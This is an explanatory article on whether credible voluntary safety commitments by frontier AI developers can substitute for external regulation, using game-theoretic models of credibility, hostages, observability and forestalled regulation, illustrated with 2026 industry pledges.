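# Credible self-binding safety commitments by AI developers versus external regulation

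## What are self-binding commitments, and what would they replace?

A self-binding commitment is a restriction that a company places on its own future conduct, together with something that makes breaking it harmful to the company or impossible. In artificial intelligence, these commitments come from developers of the largest general-purpose models and usually concern danger. A developer promises to pause training, or to hold back a release until it has added safeguards, once a model can do something such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. A binding rule is set by a public authority, backed by legal penalties, and applies whether or not the developer agrees. A government worried about dangerous models can accept the promise or impose the rule, but it is hard to know when an only partly credible promise would achieve what the rule would.

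The United States faced this choice in late 2026. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary four-point plan with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interpreted this as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) called the plan in many ways a positive step, while Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* took the opposing view. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed training its next model and called for legislation in the same essay.

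### Why a developer left alone buys too little safety

Safety costs the developer money and slows its work. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay prevents a theft of the model or a catastrophe, the benefit goes mostly to people who have no stake in Anthropic.

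Let *s* be a developer's safety effort on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.8 costs the developer 3 and lowers the expected harm by 10, of which only 2 would have fallen on the developer. Society would gain 7, but the developer would lose 1, so it stays at 0.4. Economists call the other 8, the harm that falls on others, an externality. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, applied this idea to AI, arguing that developers rush and underinvest in safety because they stand to gain trillions from automating the economy and would not pay for the worst outcomes. The survey did not test this argument, though the conclusion follows from the incentives if the premises hold.

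The textbook remedy, proposed in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, is to make the company pay for the damage. A developer that expected to pay the full 10 would spend the 3. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts that this works for catastrophes. A company that owes more than it owns is "judgment-proof", meaning that damages beyond its assets no longer affect its decisions, and a court can award damages only after the harm, which may be irreversible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) partly disagrees. It finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, but it identifies another obstacle, which is that when many systems interact, it is hard to prove whose system caused a harm.

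The two positions are probably compatible. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for many ordinary accidents but only a small part of a pandemic. An essay in Lawfare argues that liability law has an important but subsidiary role, and that administrative regulation is the better choice if only one is possible. Amodei wants both, according to the part of his essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability therefore closes some of the gap between 0.4 and 0.8, and promises and rules are competing ways to close the rest.

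### The forms that promises and rules take

Developers' commitments come in four main forms:

- A published safety framework states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example.
- A pledge to government is a public undertaking without legal force, like the Joint Commitment of September 2026.
- A contract brings in an outside party with agreed rights or duties. The signatories of the White House plan agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) records.
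- A change of corporate governance alters who inside the company decides. The same signatories aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

Some promises fit these categories only loosely. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the ten Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting with King Charles III, and a non-profit foundation drafted them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed them by early December 2026.

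Anthropic's six-week delay is voluntary restraint under the definition used here. It would be a self-binding commitment only if Anthropic stood to lose something by restarting early. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough to resume. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some reason to believe that the delay happened, but the disclosure does not stop the company from ending it early.

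Rules also take four main forms, and they differ in how much they leave to the developer:

- A disclosure duty compels publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, as Tam, in *United States*, summarises.
- A mandatory audit sends in an independent checker. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.
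- A licence makes training or release depend on prior official approval. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems.
- A compute limit caps the computation that goes into a model or that one developer holds. A ban on training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations (a figure chosen only for illustration) would be one.

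Crossing a compute *threshold*, by contrast, triggers duties, such as notifying the government before a large training run, but the run may still go ahead.

A single statute can combine several of these forms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legislative proposal from Anthropic that would require developers to publish a framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. It would also give a public agency the authority to block risky models. Most of the developers' duties concern disclosure and auditing. The agency's power to block models works more like a licence, because the developer would no longer make the final decision on release.

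### A promise as a move in a game

Whether a government should accept a developer's promise depends on what the developer will do afterwards, and the developer knows the government is thinking about this. Game theory is the standard tool for such problems. In a *sequential game*, one player, the *first mover*, acts, and the other responds after seeing the move. A player's *best response* is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

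Here is a small game in which the regulator moves first. Higher numbers are better for the player concerned.

```
Regulator
|-- imposes the rule ............... regulator 2, developer 1
|-- accepts the promise
        Developer
        |-- keeps it ............... regulator 3, developer 2
        |-- breaks it .............. regulator 0, developer 3
```

The regulator would most like the developer to keep its promise without a rule, because writing and enforcing a rule takes effort. The developer also prefers keeping its promise to being bound by a rule, but it would most like to avoid the rule and then break the promise.

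Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, starting from the last move. At the final step the developer gets 2 for keeping its promise and 3 for breaking it, so it breaks it. The regulator foresees this and imposes the rule, which brings it 2, rather than accept the promise and get 0. Both players end up worse off than if the developer had made and kept a promise that the regulator believed. The regulator gets 2 instead of 3, and the developer gets 1 instead of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes the same problem with two prisoners who agree to stay silent, one answering the police before the other. The second prisoner gains by betraying the first, and the first foresees this, so neither keeps the agreement.

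Now suppose the developer faces a penalty of 2 for breaking the promise, perhaps through a forfeited deposit or a lost lawsuit. Its payoff from breaking the promise falls from 3 to 1, so keeping it becomes the developer's best response, and the regulator accepts. The developer never incurs the penalty and ends with 2 instead of 1. That gain is the developer's reason to bind itself by making one of its own options worse.

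In practice the regulator will be unsure whether the developer will keep the promise. The promise's credibility, *k*, is the probability the regulator assigns to the developer keeping it when doing so puts the developer at a disadvantage. Accepting the promise is then worth 3*k* to the regulator on average, and the rule is worth 2, so in this game the regulator should accept only if *k* is above two thirds.

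Threats can be as empty as promises. Suppose the order of play is reversed, so the developer first decides whether to hold back a model and the regulator then decides whether to legislate. If the developer holds back, it gets 2 and the regulator gets 3. If it presses ahead, the regulator can pass a law (developer 1, regulator 1) or do nothing (developer 3, regulator 2). In this example, legislating is so slow and contentious that the regulator would rather live with the risk. A developer that believed the threat "Hold back, or we will legislate" would hold back, since it prefers 2 to 1. Holding back and threatening to legislate form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each is a best response to the other, because the regulator never has to act on the threat. But a developer that reasons backwards from the regulator's choice sees that the regulator would do nothing, so it presses ahead.

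A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules such cases out. It is a set of plans, one for each player, in which every player would choose its best response at every point of the tree, including points that play never reaches. So no player relies on a threat or promise that another would not carry out. The idea is Reinhard Selten's. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize describes it as a way to exclude empty threats and promises.

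Moving first can be an advantage, but only if the first mover can't reverse its move. *Part 4*, a set of teaching notes by smasoudrezvani, gives a standard example in which two firms choose how much to produce, one after the other, and the price is *a* minus their total output. With no production costs, the follower's best response to a leader's output *q* is (*a* − *q*)/2. The leader anticipates this and produces *a*/2, so the follower produces *a*/4 and earns half the leader's profit. If the leader could quietly revise its output afterwards, the follower would have no reason to produce less in response. A developer that makes a promise before a regulator acts is in the leader's position only to the extent that it cannot take the promise back.

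### Three tests for a substitute

A promise substitutes for a rule if the government could omit the rule without losing any safety. Three tests determine whether it could, and the same invented numbers illustrate all three. Without a promise or a rule, a developer chooses a safety level *s* of 0.4. The rule would require 0.9, but its *enforcement rate* *e*, the probability that it changes the developer's conduct, is 0.6. Average safety under the rule is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The developer promises a level *r* of 0.8.

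The *level* test is whether the promise, if kept, would produce as much safety as the rule would in practice. Here it would, since 0.8 exceeds 0.7. The rule requires more on paper, so comparing the promise with an ideal version of the rule would give the wrong answer. Some rules can even reduce safety. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general model and another adapts it. A legal minimum below the safety level the two would have reached without it can lead the first company to cut its investment, and safety drops to the minimum. Promises can also fail to add safety. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, and if that reading is right, the guaranteed *r* in that version of the framework adds nothing to what OpenAI would have done anyway.

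The *durability* test is whether the promise holds when keeping it starts to hurt the developer. If breaking the promise returns the developer to 0.4, average safety under the promise is 0.8*k* + 0.4(1 − *k*), which reaches 0.7 only when *k* is at least 0.75. The pressure to break a promise usually comes from competition, and Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to abandon an earlier safety guarantee as an example.

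The *coverage* test concerns developers who promised nothing. If a second company of the same size makes no promise and stays at 0.4, the average is only 0.6 even if the first is certain to keep its word, while the rule would have brought both to 0.7. The average also makes the voluntary plan look better than it is, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Thomas argues that voluntary frameworks have no means of stopping rivals from undercutting a company that invests in safety, and Amodei himself, according to UA.News, holds that only law can secure wide compliance. Still, a voluntary plan should be compared with the rule actually available. An American statute would bind every developer within its reach, whether or not they had signed a commitment, but it would have trouble binding a laboratory in China, and a voluntary plan should not be faulted for a gap that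 the statute shares.

Developers may want the rule for the same reason. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* also finds cases in which well-chosen minimum standards leave both companies better off and the technology safer, because each can rely on the other's investment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a voluntary route to a similar result, in which developers may join binding safety agreements and face sanctions if they break them. Even these agreements need peers or an institution able to impose the sanctions.

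A promise that fails one of the tests may still be worth having alongside a rule. The two are *complements* when each makes the other more effective. Suppose *k* is only 0.25, so the promise alone yields 0.5, but the developer's published framework helps inspectors know what to look for and raises *e* from 0.6 to 0.9. Adding the rule then brings average safety to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, a gain of 0.36, compared with the 0.3 the rule would have added without the promise. California's disclosure law works partly this way, since it requires large developers to publish a document that some developers already wrote by choice.

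The same weak promise does damage if it persuades the government to wait. A two-year wait would mean two years at 0.5 instead of the 0.7 the rule would have given, and the promise would have merely *delayed* the rule. Restraining oneself so that a rule becomes less likely or weaker is called *forestalling regulation*, and a developer can succeed at it with a promise that fails all three tests. It is hard to say whether the White House plan had this effect. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, and that none had become law by late November 2026. But he also describes an administration that largely favoured voluntary safeguards, so the bills might have stalled without any pledge.

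## What makes a developer's promise credible?

To estimate *k*, a regulator has to judge whether the developer will still want to keep its promise when doing so requires a major sacrifice. The developer may be lying, but even a sincere developer whose aims stay the same may later find that breaking the promise is its better choice.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem can arise even when a government wants what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do. In one of their examples, the best outcome is for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and nobody would if people were sure that the government would never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is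 worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment equals *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*), where *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expected, *u*\* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Inflation above what people expected lowers unemployment, so a government that sets policy afresh each year is tempted to create more than they expect. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and unemployment stays at *u*\*.

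Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a government considers the whole future at every step. People act early, based on what they expect the government to do later. When the government then decides, it treats those actions as fixed and ignores how the expectation of its decision influenced them.

A promise to pause training has the same structure. The benefits come early, when the regulator holds off, cautious researchers join the company and customers feel reassured. By the time a model reaches the dangerous capability, the developer has already received most of those benefits, and only the losses from pausing remain. A law against building would solve the problem in the flood plain. A developer that wants to avoid a comparable law has to find another way to bind its later decisions.

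### Gaining by giving up options

Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how a person can gain by removing some of his own choices. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot cancel it, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

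Schelling himself points out a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, since it will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A penalty that someone can waive therefore binds only if that person will refuse to waive it. To guard against this, the buyer could make the same bet with many people, so that reaching them all would be expensive, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

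Bets of this kind help one side at the other's expense, but a promise can help both. It is needed whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. Schelling observes that corporations have a "right" to be sued, which benefits them because lenders would be reluctant to lend to a company that nobody could sue. He adds that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain at all, so being judgment-proof can hurt a developer too.

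Schelling also warns against vague limits. If a threat depends on someone crossing a line that has no objective definition, both sides will look for reasons to say that nobody has crossed it, because carrying out the threat would hurt them both. A developer that promises to pause when a model "significantly" raises some risk will be tempted to evade the promise in the same way. Schelling recommends dividing a large undertaking into small steps, so that each side can test the other's good faith with little at stake. A safety framework that requires little until one critical capability appears, and then a complete pause, gives outsiders few earlier chances to test the developer's good faith.

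### Hostages

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes threats, which rivals make against each other, from commitments that support exchange. Its main device is the *hostage*, something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) applies this device to a supplier who must buy specialised equipment before knowing whether the customer will take delivery.

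A made-up example shows how his model works. The goods will turn out to be worth between 0 and 1 to the customer, with every value equally likely. The supplier's equipment costs 0.1 and has no other use, and making the goods costs another 0.3. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 0.5 to break even on average, and the customer cancels whenever the goods are worth less than that. Suppose instead that the customer agrees to pay the supplier 0.1 if it cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of 0.4. The customer takes delivery whenever the goods are worth more than 0.3, because cancelling would cost it 0.1 anyway, and its average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.145. The customer gets a lower price by putting its own money at risk. For a developer, the equivalent of the lower price would be a less strict rule.

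Someone who holds a hostage, meaning something valuable handed over to secure a promise, may want to keep it. Williamson notes that a supplier holding a buyer's money as security can provoke a cancellation or seize the money on a technicality. He suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally, and must hand one over only to show that he is reliable, should offer the ugly one because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Similarly, if a developer puts down a deposit to secure a safety promise, the body that decides whether the developer broke the promise should not receive the money.

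A hostage can bind the player who posts it even if it is worthless to the other player. Raub (2009) shows this in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, using a simple game with the same structure as the earlier one between regulator and developer. A player who has posted a hostage honours the other's trust as long as the hostage is worth more to him than the gain from abusing that trust. In the earlier game, the developer's gain was 1.

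This simple model also implies that people would post hostages of any size, since they never expect to lose them. Raub finds that implausible, and his extended model allows for things going wrong through bad luck. A developer could likewise lose a large deposit because an evaluator made a mistake, which is a legitimate reason to refuse to post one.

### The test for keeping a promise

Few developers hand over a deposit. More often they put at risk the trust of governments, customers and staff. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because the parties value their future dealings more than the immediate gain from cheating. Combining that idea with the hostage gives a simple test. A developer keeps its promise if

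```
G ≤ d ( F + δV / (1 − δ) )
```

Here *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *d* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty, *V* is the value of being trusted in each period, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the developer gives the next period relative to the present one. If a breach is detected, the developer loses *F* now and *V* in every later period. Those later losses are worth δ*V* + δ²*V* + δ³*V* + …, which sums to δ*V*/(1 − δ). The developer loses nothing if the breach goes undetected, so the whole loss is multiplied by *d*. Raub's condition is essentially the case in which detection is certain and future trust is worth nothing.

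Suppose *G* = 10, *d* = 0.5, *F* = 2 and *V* = 1. If δ is 0.9, future trust is worth 9 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × (2 + 9) = 5.5, so the developer breaks its promise. If δ is 0.95, future trust is worth 19 and the right-hand side is 10.5, so the developer keeps it.

The regulator usually doesn't know *G*, which is one reason credibility is a matter of degree. Suppose it thinks *G* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. Then *k* is the right-hand side divided by 20, which is 0.525 when δ is 0.95 and 0.275 when δ is 0.9. In the earlier durability test, the promise matched the rule only if *k* was at least 0.75. With δ at 0.95, the penalty would have to rise from 2 to 11 for *k* to reach 0.75.

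The formula may overstate the effect of reputation, because it assumes that a developer caught breaking its word loses trust forever. If people forgive after three periods, the lost trust is worth only about 2.7 even with δ at 0.95, and the right-hand side falls from 10.5 to about 2.4. Governments that depend on a few suppliers may well forgive quickly.

### Why a race weakens the promise

δ measures more than patience. It also includes the chance that there will be a next period in which trust still matters. Suppose a developer would otherwise weight the next period at 0.95, but each period brings a 10 per cent chance that the race ends with one company taking the whole market. The loser then has no business in which trust is useful, and the winner may be too powerful to need it. The effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the right-hand side of the test falls from 10.5 to just under 4. *G*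 probably rises as well, because near the finish a short delay can cost the developer everything.

Promises are even less credible when both parties know when their dealings will end. Williamson discusses Lester Telser's model of agreements in which the only sanction is to stop dealing with the other party, and notes that cooperation breaks down in any finite sequence of such dealings. In the last round, neither party has future dealings to lose, so both cheat. Since both expect this, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

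How much this matters depends on whether AI is a race with one winner. If several developers keep selling comparable models for decades, δ stays high and *V* may be large, since hospitals and governments have good reasons to buy from a company they trust. But a developer that expects one company to win soon will act as if δ were low, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Seeing whether the developer has bound itself

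The regulator must also be able to see that the developer has tied its hands. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed how fragile the advantage of moving first can be when the second player sees the first move imperfectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game much like his, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
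|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower that sees the leader's move perfectly does best to copy it. The leader therefore plays S and gets 4.80, instead of the 3.20 it would get from C.

Now suppose the follower receives a wrong signal 1 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the leader played S, it will treat a signal of C as an error and still play S. But then the leader can switch to C and collect 6.40, so S cannot be an equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which each player settles on one action. The only such equilibrium is C against C, where the leader gets 3.20 and loses the advantage of moving first. In the same way, a regulator that is certain a developer has bound itself, and dismisses all evidence to the contrary, gives the developer a reason not to bind itself.

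Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the analysis should not be limited to pure strategies. If the players may randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the original one. With 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S after a signal of S, but a little less than half the time after a signal of C, which is enough to keep the leader playing S most of the time. The leader still gets about 4.78 on average, and 4.60 with 10 per cent noise. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to several leaders and followers in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They found that when the noise is small, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives in all but exceptional games.

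The experiment mostly supported the reply. Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of students play each version for five rounds, changing partners every time. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. But the students learned the leader's true move after every round. A regulator may never find out whether a training run really stopped, and may face the decisive case only once. The first round is therefore the better comparison, and half the pairs in the first round with 10 per cent noise ended at the outcome Bagwell predicted.

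A regulator can sometimes pay to observe a developer's commitments more precisely, for example by hiring inspectors to check whether a promise restricts the developer's management. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a similar situation, in which the second player can buy a more precise signal of the first player's move. The model has an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

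### Costly signals

Another way to judge a developer's promise is to look at what the developer gives up. Raub describes an employee who buys a house near his new job. The purchase makes leaving more expensive and also suggests that he does not expect a better offer elsewhere. These effects are different, because a sacrifice may reveal what someone intends without changing what he will later want to do.

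In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea of costly signals to AI. Their report, *Decoding Intentions*, describes four kinds of cost. Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon. Sunk costs are incurred at the start and can't be recovered, while instalment costs continue over time. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender of the signal can offset them later through its conduct. One example in the report is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a comparable product.

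Tying hands raises *F* or *V* in the formula, while a sunk cost changes neither. Once Anthropic's six-week delay of 2026 is over, the lost weeks will not make another delay cheaper or more binding. A regulator may still infer from the delay that Anthropic cares more about safety than the regulator had assumed, and that Anthropic's *G* is therefore lower. The inference would be stronger if the regulator knew that Anthropic had no other reason to wait, such as a shortage of chips or unfinished engineering.

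### Promises kept with some probability

Economists also model partial credibility by treating a broken promise as a random event, an approach William Roberds introduced in 1987. In the model, a policymaker announces the best plan it can make, but in each period there is a fixed chance that someone will discard it and write a new one. Everybody knows this chance and acts on it. Ernst Schaumburg and Andrea Tambalotti applied the idea to central banks in 2007, with each new governor free to drop the predecessor's plan. Davide Debortoli and Ricardo Nunes applied it to taxation in 2010.

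A developer's promise faces a similar risk whenever the chief executive or the owners change. A promise with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each quarter has about a 66 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 43 per cent chance of surviving two. A value of *k* therefore means little without a date. The same promise can be quite credible for next spring's model but not for the model after next.

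But in these models the chance of abandoning the plan does not usually depend on how tempting it is to do so. That suits a change of governor better than a race, in which a developer is most likely to drop its promise when keeping it is most expensive. A regulator that estimates *k* from quiet years will probably set it too high. (How much safety a half-credible promise yields is a separate calculation, which belongs with partial enforcement.)

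### What each device changes

In the case where the promise just holds, *G* is 10, δ is 0.95 and the right-hand side is 10.5. A safety framework that the developer can amend as it likes carries no penalty, so *F* is 0, the right-hand side falls to 9.5 and the promise fails. Publishing a precise framework still helps by raising *d*, because outsiders then know what would count as a breach. But the developer can rewrite the framework before breaking it, and then outsiders have no breach to detect, only a change of policy that they may or may not punish.

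A safety framework would be more binding if the developer could amend it only slowly. Schelling imagines a buyer's agent whose directors have authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent cannot offer more. If a developer had to give a year's public notice before weakening its framework, and its lead over rivals lasted only a few months, it would gain little by breaking its promise. *G* would therefore fall, but only if the developer could not also shorten the notice period.

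Corporate governance makes a promise more credible mainly by changing whose interests count in the company's decisions. A public benefit corporation has a charter that names a public purpose, which the directors must weigh alongside profit. This lets them accept a costly pause but does little to make them accept one, and under Delaware law only shareholders who hold a minimum stake can sue to enforce the duty. Shareholders can also vote to change the charter. A trust that appoints directors goes further, because trustees who own no shares gain little from an early release. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent.

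Formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, on which Toner sat, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. The dispute was not about a specific safety promise, so it is weak evidence on whether a board would enforce one. But it does show that employees and investors not mentioned in the charter may be able to undo a board's decision.

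A contract with a penalty raises *F* directly. But the other party can release the developer from it, as the third party in Schelling's bet could release the buyer. An investor or cloud provider that would share the profits of an early launch is likely to do so. A foundation with no stake in the launch would be a better counterparty, and several counterparties would be better than one. The contract also needs to define a breach precisely, or the developer will argue that none occurred. Whether a court would enforce such a penalty is a legal question.

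Outside evaluators raise *d*. If they raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, the right-hand side rises from 10.5 to 18.9. In the harsher case where δ is 0.9, it rises only to 9.9, and the developer still breaks its promise. Even very good detection may therefore not make up for a short future. Evaluators can also check only what they can observe. Schelling notes that when nobody can see whether a party has kept its promise, the bargain has to refer to something visible instead. An evaluator can confirm that a developer ran a certain test and kept the model off its public servers, but will find it much harder to confirm that the developer took reasonable care. The developer can also defeat the check if it chooses the evaluator, pays it and controls its access, as a company that hires its own auditor under the White House plan may be able to do.

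Employees also raise *d*, and they often see things an evaluator does not, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test. If evaluators would catch half of all breaches and staff would independently expose 40 per cent, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the right-hand side becomes 14.7. The employer can weaken this check through confidentiality agreements or dismissals. Employees may also choose to keep quiet if they own shares that would lose value when the breach became public.

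## What happens if the developer commits first?

Suppose a developer binds itself completely, either by building in safeguards that it cannot remove or by signing a contract that nobody will waive, so *k* is 1. The government then decides whether a law is still worth the effort, and the developer will have chosen its promise with that decision in mind. Economists have studied this order of moves mainly in pollution control, where firms often clean up before anyone orders them to. The models below assume that promises hold.

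### Keeping citizens out of politics

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) describe a three-stage game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. First, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, citizens see the cuts and decide whether to organise for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the law's strictness depends on how much each side spends. Third, the firms compete for customers, with production costs that depend on how much pollution they have to cut in total.

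Organising takes effort for citizens, who have to find out how the pollution affects them, work out which policy would help and agree on a common position. There are fewer firms, and they already know what regulation would cost them, so the model sets their organising cost at zero.

Because of these costs, citizens gain less from pollution cuts won through a law than from the same cuts made voluntarily. Firms can therefore offer somewhat smaller cuts than the law would bring, and citizens will still prefer to stay out of politics. But the offer has to be binding. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that a firm could build the cuts into its production technology, or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how the firm logs a forest.

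An invented example, with AI developers in place of polluters, shows how the offer depends on the cost of organising. Safety of *s* is worth 10*s* to citizens and costs the developers 10*s*². If the developers have promised *r* and citizens organise anyway, the law closes half the remaining gap, so safety rises from *r* to (1 + *r*)/2. That rise is worth 5(1 − *r*) to citizens. They organise only if it exceeds their cost of organising, *f*. To keep them at home, the developers must promise at least 1 − *f*/5. If they promise nothing and citizens organise, the law sets safety at 0.5, which costs the developers 2.5. (The example leaves out lobbying expenses.)

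| Cost of organising | Promise | Law follows? | Safety | Citizens' net benefit | Developers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When organising costs 6, citizens don't organise even if the developers promise nothing, so the developers make no promise. When it costs 1, the developers would have to promise 0.8 to prevent the law. That would cost them 6.4, far more than the law would, so they prefer regulation. They restrain themselves only at intermediate costs of organising, and they do so less as that cost rises.

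The general model has the same pattern, except that firms may still restrain themselves when organising is very cheap, because organised citizens also have to pay for lobbying. If lobbying is expensive enough, firms can profitably forestall the law even when organising is free.

Helping citizens to organise can therefore backfire. In the example, a subsidy that cut the cost of organising from 6 to 4 would lead the developers to make a promise they would not otherwise have made. But a subsidy that cut it from 3 to 2 would lead them to drop their promise, and citizens' net benefit would fall from 4 to 3. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about funding consumer groups. However, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in the second case, and citizens lose only because they pay for the campaign. People in other countries, who would be exposed to the same AI systems without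 paying for the campaign, would be better off with the law than with the promise.

### When both sides gain

At an organising cost of 3, the promise leaves everyone in the example better off than a law imposed on developers who had promised nothing. The developers pay 1.6 instead of 2.5. Citizens get 4 from the promise. The law would have given them 5, but only 2 after the organising cost, so they accept a little less safety to avoid that cost.

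Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. Firms are better off because they forestall a law only when that is cheaper for them. The promise also makes organising a better option for citizens, who would get more safety and spend less on lobbying than if the firms had promised nothing. If citizens still choose not to organise, they must be at least as well off as if they had, and so better off than they would have been without the promise.

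The proof requires that spending by one side not greatly change how much influence the other side's next dollar buys. If that holds, a promise makes citizens less eager to lobby and firms more determined to resist, so the law adds less than it would have without the promise, but total safety still rises. Otherwise, a promise could weaken the citizens' campaign so much that they settle for less than they could have won without it.

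Citizens must also know what the developers have promised. In the example, citizens who believe they have been offered 0.4 will not organise. If the developers then deliver only 0.1, citizens get a benefit of 1, whereas they would have got 2 by organising against developers who had promised nothing. Citizens can easily make this mistake about AI, because few can tell from a safety framework how much protection it provides.

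Even when both sides gain, the outcome may be far from ideal. In the model, lobbying produces weaker laws than would be best for society, because citizens are numerous and each hopes that others will pay for the campaign. Voluntary restraint can provide even less protection than those laws. Firms have a similar problem, because each would like the others to make the pollution cuts that forestall the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting an industry agree on common pollution limits, which competition authorities might otherwise treat as collusion.

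### A regulator with less to gain

In many countries an agency prepares the case for a law and a legislature decides whether to pass it. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) study this arrangement in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. In their model, the regulator wants what is best for society, including the firm, and proposes a law that would achieve it. The legislature passes the law with probability *p*. The regulator can raise *p* by gathering evidence and answering objections, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. If the law fails, the firm does only what it committed to at the start.

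The main result is that the regulator puts less effort into the law when the developer has already done more on safety. The regulator keeps working until the expected benefit of a little more effort no longer justifies it, and it reaches that point sooner when the law would add less.

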